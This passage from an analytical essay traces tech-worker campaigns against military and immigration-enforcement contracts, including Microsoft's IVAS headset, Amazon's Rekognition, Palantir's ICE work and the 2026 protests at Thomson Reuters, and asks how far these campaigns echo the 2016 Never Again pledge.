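Soldiers who tested the headset did more to end it than the engineers who objected to it. *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Seck, 2026) describes findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. After nearly $2 billion of investment, almost 10,000 headsets were obsolete and would stay in storage. Soldiers found them difficult to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and the Army had started production with little evidence that they worked in the field. Yet when Microsoft (2025) announced that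 it was handing the programme to Anduril, a defence technology company, one of its vice-presidents called the headset "a product that soldiers love".

The Army approved the transfer in April 2025. It does not intend to field any version of the device, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Anduril won a $159 million contract that September to develop prototypes of a successor. Microsoft may still be involved, because the 2025 agreement made Azure Anduril's preferred cloud service for IVAS and Anduril's other AI work.

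### Rekognition

Workers at Amazon took up a campaign that outsiders had begun. Rekognition, a service from Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, can recognize and track faces in images and video. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon had been marketing it heavily to police departments. At a protest on 18 June, the ACLU set out to deliver more than 150,000 petition signatures, a letter from nearly 70 groups and another from Amazon shareholders (ACLU, *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition*, 2018).

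The employees' letter to Bezos followed within days. Its text, in Privacy SOS's *Amazon workers demand the company stop selling face surveillance tech to police*, makes three demands:

- stop selling face recognition to law enforcement
- stop providing computing services to Palantir and any other partner that helps ICE
- disclose which law enforcement agencies use Amazon's services, and how

More than 100 people signed the letter at first, and KING 5, a Seattle television station, reported more than 450 signatures by October. Gizmodo Australia wrote that the demand about Palantir was new because employees were asking the company to expel a customer from its cloud, whereas earlier employee letters had asked a company to cancel a particular contract.

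The passage most similar to the pledge in any of these disputes comes near the end of the Amazon letter. The signers wrote that they understood "how IBM's systems were employed in the 1940s to help Hitler", that IBM had not taken responsibility, and that "We will not let that happen again." They also declared, "We refuse to build the platform that powers ICE". The pledge's signers had likewise cited IBM, promised "never again" and refused to help with mass deportation. The letter does not mention the pledge, and its drafters could have learned about IBM elsewhere, but with so many similarities in such a short text, it is likely that at least one of them had read the pledge. Because the letter's signers were anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether any of them had also signed the pledge. Although the letter uses the language of refusal, it is a petition and contains no promise to resign.

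Bezos did not respond at first. In October an employee, whose identity Medium's editors had verified, published an essay defending the letter. The same week, Bezos told a conference that if big tech companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, "this country is going to be in trouble", as Packt Hub reported.

Management finally addressed the question at a staff meeting in November. Bezos passed it to Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon Web Services at the time. According to a transcript in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*, Jassy said Rekognition had helped stop human trafficking and reunite missing children with their parents. He said that customers who broke Amazon's terms or violated people's constitutional rights would lose the service, and that specifying the rules was often the government's job. One employee told BuzzFeed News that it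 was hard to trust a safeguard that worked only "post-mortem", after the harm.

On 10 June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for one year. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* calls this a reversal of the company's long defence of such use. The police murder of George Floyd had set off protests across the United States, and activists feared that faulty matches would lead to unjust arrests of demonstrators. IBM had abandoned general-purpose face recognition two days earlier. Outside researchers had also found that Rekognition struggled to identify the gender of people with darker skin, which Amazon disputed. Amazon said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2020) that it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass suitable rules.

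The workers' contribution is hard to identify among these causes. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now credits years of pressure from "civil society groups, investors, and other advocates", and does not mention employees. Employees may have kept the issue under discussion inside the company. But Amazon had resisted their objections for two years, and it halted police use within weeks of Floyd's death.

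Campaigners wanted more than a pause. Fight for the Future, another digital rights group, called the moratorium "nothing more than a public relations stunt", according to Axios' *Amazon to halt police use of its facial recognition technology* (2020). In May 2021, Amazon extended the ban "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Computer Weekly notes that it gave no explanation. In June 2024, Amazon maintained that it still did not let police use the face-comparison feature, but Biometric Update reported a lawsuit in which a former employee, Charles Forrest, accused the company of selling Rekognition to British law enforcement.

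### Who should decide

Smith, Nadella and Jassy all made versions of the same argument. Voters choose governments, and governments answer to legislatures and courts, so these institutions should decide how to equip the army and what limits to put on the police. A company's employees have no mandate to overrule them. Nadella told CNN that the matter was not about "50 people or 100 people or even 100,000 people".

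This argument has considerable merit. People who worry about the power of technology companies would not usually want a few hundred anonymous employees, or one chief executive, to decide a country's defence policy.

But a government's right to decide what to buy does not oblige any company to sell. Google did not overrule the government when it stayed out of JEDI, and Smith wrote that Microsoft had "readily decided" to take part. Opinio Juris' *Microsoft's Moral Abdication* (2019) objects that "withhold" was the wrong word for the HoloLens contract, because Microsoft was developing new technology for the Army, so refusing would not have meant holding back something it already had.

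The companies also did not apply the principle consistently. Amazon's moratorium denied face recognition to the police forces of elected governments before Congress had passed any law on the subject, and Microsoft announced its own moratorium on the technology.

The workers replied that they were claiming a say over their own labour. The HoloLens group wanted "a say in how our work is used", and the Amazon signers wanted "a choice in what we build". An engineer who declines to write targeting software leaves the government free to hire someone else. This argument defends the pledge's personal refusal well, and Smith more or less accepted it when he offered transfers.

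A right over one's own labour is a weaker defence of what the letters demanded, because it doesn't cover colleagues who were glad to do weapons work and would have to stop if Microsoft gave it up. The HoloLens group had a partial answer, which was that engineers often cannot know where their work will end up, so individual choice means little unless the company has a rule about which uses it allows. That supports their demand for a published policy and for honest information about projects, but it doesn't show that the policy has to exclude weapons.

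### Counting the protests

A count of newspaper reports suggests that these disputes took place when such activism was at its peak. In *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, Abdalla (2025) searched an archive of US newspapers for political or social action, individual or collective, by workers at Google and Microsoft. Nearly 12,000 articles yielded 153 actions between the late 1980s and March 2025. The number of actions peaked in the late 2010s and then declined, and Google's workers were more active than Microsoft's.

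Anonymous leaks to the press made up 22% of the actions. Quiet protests, such as petitions and discussions on internal forums, made up another 22%, and lawsuits against the employer made up 16%. Resignations and public protests became a noticeable share of the actions only after 2015.

Only 22 of the 153 actions were pro-Palestinian or generally anti-war. The largest cause was working conditions, such as pay and employment status, at 28%. Pro-Palestinian actions were more than twice as common as general anti-war ones, so at most seven were general anti-war protests like those over Maven and HoloLens.

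Recent protests at Microsoft have been more confrontational than the letters of 2018 and 2019. In 2025 Joe Lopez, an engineer, interrupted Nadella's keynote speech with a pro-Palestinian protest. Microsoft fired another employee who had called the head of its AI business a "war profiteer". The HoloLens group had used the same term for what its members feared becoming.

Abdalla suggests that harsher treatment of protesters may explain the decline since 2020, but editors' loss of interest may also explain it, and the data cannot separate the two. The archive omits many smaller publications. Only about 40% of the actions also appeared in Collective Action in Tech, a separate database of workers' protests. Journalists are also more likely to cover some methods than others. A leak to a journalist is likely to produce an article, while an internal petition or an engineer's quiet move to another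 team gives newspapers nothing to report. The refusals that Smith's transfer policy made possible would therefore be almost invisible in these figures.

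## Immigration enforcement: No Tech for ICE and later campaigns

The signers of the Never Again pledge refused to "facilitate mass deportations", so campaigns against supplying ICE fit the pledge's text more closely than the disputes over drones and headsets do. The campaigns began in 2017 and revived after federal agents killed two people in Minneapolis in January 2026. No large technology company is known to have given up ICE work because its employees asked, and most of the firms that withdrew were under pressure from outsiders.

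### The Extreme Vetting Initiative

In July 2017 ICE invited technology companies to a meeting about the Extreme Vetting Initiative, a plan to screen immigrants with machine learning and social media monitoring. ICE wanted to use the software to judge whether someone would be a "positively contributing member of society". The phrase was close to the wording of Trump's first travel ban, and one critic called the initiative "a digital Muslim ban".

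IBM attended the meeting. That November, the Center for Media Justice and other groups started a petition urging IBM to renounce the plan, according to Fortune's *Rights Groups Are Urging IBM to Renounce Trump’s ‘Extreme Vetting’ Proposal* (2017). The groups cited IBM's public support for "Dreamers", immigrants who came to the US illegally as children, rather than the wartime history the pledge had cited. IBM did not respond to questions about the petition. In October, a vice-president had told a non-profit that it was "premature to speculate" about a bid. He or she added that IBM would not work on anything contrary to its values, including its opposition to discrimination, which left the company free to decide later whether the plan was discriminatory.

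More than 50 technical experts also told the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, that no software could reliably measure what ICE wanted to know. ICE dropped the machine learning in May 2018. Sharma (2019) notes in *The National Vetting Enterprise* that the department did not acknowledge its critics and said only that it could find no ready-made tool. The department then gave General Dynamics a $113 million contract for 180 analysts to do the screening, and continued to combine databases. Tang (2026) reports in *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* that in October 2026 ICE moved a system for tracking visa screening onto Palantir's software without taking bids.

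### No Tech for ICE

Mijente, a Latino and immigrant-rights organization, has run the No Tech for ICE campaign since 2018. Its organizers had noticed that ICE was arresting people in "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with the agency, and was apparently using the cities' own data to do so. Mijente and two legal groups commissioned a research firm to identify ICE's technology suppliers. The resulting report, *Who's Behind ICE?*, named Amazon as ICE's main cloud provider and Palantir as its supplier of case-management software, according to Axios' *Amazon, Palantir play "key" role in immigration enforcement* (2018). *The Fight Against Big Tech's Impact on Deportations* (Batista, 2025) adds that agents had used Palantir's software to find and arrest relatives of children who had crossed the border alone.

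Mijente then tried to make it harder for Palantir to hire. Its campaigners protested at 20 campus job fairs, and students promised not to work for companies with ICE contracts. In *Trump’s War on Immigrants Wouldn’t Be Possible Without Big Tech* (2025), Mijente organizer Cinthya Rodriguez says she believes this hurt Palantir's recruitment for a time and helped push its headquarters out of the Bay Area, but she gives no figures for either effect.

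Employees also campaigned, and in 2018 some at Microsoft and Salesforce petitioned against immigration contracts. In 2019 some workers publicly quit or deleted code they had written, according to a Mozilla Foundation timeline. But Levi, who writes mainly about large companies, concludes that the letters of those years "had no effect on corporate policy". He thinks workers asked too politely because they believed in Silicon Valley's professed values, and that many lost interest when Joe Biden became president, although deportations continued. Chief executives also told staff that the company would lose all its government business if it dropped ICE. Levi is unsure whether this is true, but he has seen the claim discourage campaigners.

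### Palantir drops its limits

Palantir has worked for ICE since at least 2014. During Trump's first term, the company cited the risk of human rights violations and said it would work only with ICE's investigators, who dealt with crimes such as drug smuggling and sex trafficking, and not directly with the division that carries out deportations. Its software still played some part in raids on undocumented immigrants. The Biden administration renewed Palantir's contract in 2022 for about $90 million, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Palantir Is Profiting from Trump's Ravenous Appetite for Deportations* (2025).

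Palantir abandoned that limit in April 2025, when it accepted a $30 million contract to build ImmigrationOS. The software helps ICE select people to arrest, deport them faster and track those who leave voluntarily. ICE awarded the contract without competition and renewed it in September, bringing its value to about $60 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations*.

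In May 2025, 13 former employees accused Palantir of abandoning its principles and helping to normalize authoritarianism. They hoped to set off a "domino effect" of resistance in Silicon Valley. NPR's *Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration* reports that Palantir employed about 4,000 people and that few former staff criticize it publicly, because most are asked to sign agreements not to. Brianna Katherine Martin, a strategist there for almost three years, resigned the same month over the company's expanding work for ICE. Some who stayed discussed whether Palantir should end the contract if ICE broke the law.

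Palantir has defended the work to employees by saying that the national conversation about immigration had shifted, and its executives regarded Trump's re-election as a mandate for stricter border control. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that uncontrolled immigration lowers working-class wages. In a letter to Amnesty International, the company wrote that its job was to be a responsible contractor and obey the law, and that it was "not an oversight authority". *Immigrant Advocates Are Targeting Tech* (Jensen, 2025) reports that Palantir also describes itself as a "data processor" whose customers use its tools on their own data.

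The mandate argument resembles the one Microsoft and Amazon made. But a supplier can still refuse, as Palantir did earlier when it declined to work directly on deportations under the same president. The "data processor" description may be accurate about who owns the data, but according to ICE's procurement documents, ImmigrationOS is for the "selection and apprehension" of immigrants.

### Why refusing to build a registry does little

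The pledge's signers mainly promised not to create a database for targeting people, but ICE can get much the same result by combining existing databases. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *WIRED* (2026), says the administration is combining information collected for purposes other than immigration enforcement. Batista lists Medicaid and housing records among the sources.

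ICE also buys data. In *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, Cox (2026) reported in August that ICE wanted to put records from the data broker LexisNexis into a Palantir system. In September ICE awarded Thomson Reuters a $125 million contract to monitor a million people. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, the data ICE had sought for this work included court and property records, social media posts, foreign travel and physical location.

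ICE can also get around laws meant to keep data from it by buying the data. After Oregon barred state agencies from sharing data with ICE, the state's motor vehicle department agreed to sell licence records to brokers, who sell data to ICE. Outsiders may not learn what data a combined system contains. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, an app that Palantir built to help ICE target immigrants.

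The engineers who built a licensing system or a benefits database could therefore have kept the pledge and still produced data that ICE uses. Engineers who write the software that combines these records face a clearer choice, but ICE needs only one company willing to supply that software. The pledge's promises to collect less data and destroy dangerous datasets are more useful, because ICE cannot buy records that were never collected or have been deleted. But few engineers have the authority to delete a company's data, and data brokers make their money by selling it.

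### The letters after Minneapolis

An ICE officer shot and killed Renée Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, and a Border Patrol agent killed Alex Pretti there on 24 January. Within two days of Pretti's death, more than 450 tech workers had signed a letter from a group called ICEout.tech. It asked chief executives to do three things:

- call the White House and demand that ICE leave US cities
- cancel all company contracts with ICE
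- speak out publicly against ICE's violence

The first demand had a precedent in October 2025, when technology leaders called the White House and Trump dropped plans to send federal forces to San Francisco. But when Axios asked more than a dozen companies about Pretti's killing, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among those that did not reply (*Tech workers urge CEOs to condemn ICE*, 2026). A few prominent individuals spoke out, including Jeff Dean of Google, who called the killing "absolutely shameful".

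By 6 February the letter had more than 1,700 signers. More than 900 Google employees had also signed a petition asking the company to end its contracts with ICE and with Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency. Google declined to comment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026). Levi counts more than a thousand signatures on a similar letter at Salesforce. Neither company is known to have cancelled a contract as a result.

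### Thomson Reuters

The longest employee campaign of 2026 took place at Thomson Reuters, which has a large office near Minneapolis. ICE pays for the company's CLEAR database, which combines public records with commercial data and can include licence plate scans. On 20 February a group called the Committee to Restore Trust asked management to explain what ICE was buying. In March about 200 employees demanded that the company let a $22.8 million ICE contract expire in May, according to LawNext's *The Legal Tech Giants Powering ICE, Part 2* (2026).

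Management held listening sessions and a company-wide meeting but reportedly shut down discussion of the contracts on the company's internal platform. On 20 March it fired Billie Little, a senior legal editor who had helped lead the committee. Little sued, alleging retaliation, while the company maintains that she disclosed confidential information and misused its systems (Ginsburg, 2026, *Thomson Reuters Is Profiting Off of ICE'S Reign of Terror*). Eleven days after the firing, the company signed a new $7.4 million contract to give Homeland Security access to CLEAR. Thomson Reuters says it forbids customers to use CLEAR to find people for deportation solely because of their immigration status.

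In August the committee asked the company to take no further business from ICE until an independent board had audited how the agency used its products. ICE had planned to give Thomson Reuters the $125 million contract without competition, but that month it opened the work to other bidders. Democracy Docket's *ICE backs off exclusive voter fraud contract with Thomson Reuters* attributes the change to public scrutiny, while ICE cited feedback from industry, which may have meant rival suppliers. ICE received only one offer, and Thomson Reuters won the contract.

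### The companies that withdrew

Employees had their clearest success at DLR Group, an architecture firm. Dozens of staff objected when they learned that the firm was helping to convert an Oklahoma prison into an ICE detention centre. The chief executive promised to stop such work and donate the $300,000 the firm had earned from it, according to *It's ICE or us* (Berlin, 2026).

Capgemini, a French technology company, announced in February 2026 that it would sell its US government subsidiary, which got 65% of its revenue from ICE. Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the French government. Unlike a cancellation, a sale allows the buyer to continue the work.

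Thomson Reuters had let two earlier immigration contracts lapse, but LexisNexis in effect took over one of them, for a service that alerted ICE when jails booked people. LexisNexis has kept its own ICE contract at every renewal, including in 2023, when more than 80 organizations asked the government to cancel it.

Berlin, who campaigns against ICE's suppliers, argues that little-known companies are the easiest to pressure because they have less practice withstanding bad publicity. DLR Group fits this theory. Capgemini had another reason to give in, since the subsidiary brought in only 0.4% of the company's revenue. But a small contract doesn't guarantee a withdrawal, because the contract Thomson Reuters employees opposed in March was also small for a company worth about $39 billion.

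### Asking executives to act

The 2016 pledge's signers said what they would refuse to do, while ICEout.tech asked chief executives to act, partly because workers had less bargaining power. Only about 270 of ICEout.tech's first 450 signers gave their names. Many of the others feared being laid off and needed their health insurance, the organizer, Anne Diemer, said, according to TechRepublic's *Hundreds of Tech Workers to CEOs* (2026). A promise to resign would have been riskier than an appeal to executives, and nobody could have held anonymous signers to it.

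But the campaigns also had different aims. In 2016 the registry did not exist, so a promise not to build it made sense. In January 2026 armed agents were already in Minneapolis, and most signers probably did no work for ICE that they could refuse. Resigning from an advertising team would not have removed any agents, whereas a few executives seemed to have changed Trump's mind about San Francisco. The different aims probably explain the demands better than weakness does, and fear of losing a job explains the missing names.

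### Traces of the pledge

Mijente's campaign shows little sign of the pledge's influence. Batista traces the campaign to arrests in sanctuary cities and to the group's own research, and immigrant-rights organizers started it. Mijente, like Ka-Ping Yee, argues that mass deportation depends on data systems, but it could easily have reached that conclusion from ICE's contracts. The students' promise not to work for ICE contractors is more strongly linked to the pledge. It used the same method, as Stanford students had in January 2017 when they refused to work for Palantir.

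The evidence of a link to the pledge is weaker for the employee campaigns than for Google in 2018. No organizer of the 2025 and 2026 campaigns appears to have publicly credited the pledge. Levi belongs to the Tech Workers Coalition, yet his history of the movement begins with the slogans of Trump's first term and does not mention the pledge. So many of the campaigns' signers were anonymous that outsiders cannot tell how many had also signed the pledge in 2016.

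The former Palantir employees came closest to the pledge's argument when they warned of injustices made possible by "the very software infrastructure we help build". But they had already left the company and promised nothing about their future work. Martin followed the pledge's method more closely by resigning over the ICE work, although, as far as is known, Palantir had not forced her to take part in it. She publicly attributed her resignation to a change in how Palantir dealt with the power of its own software.
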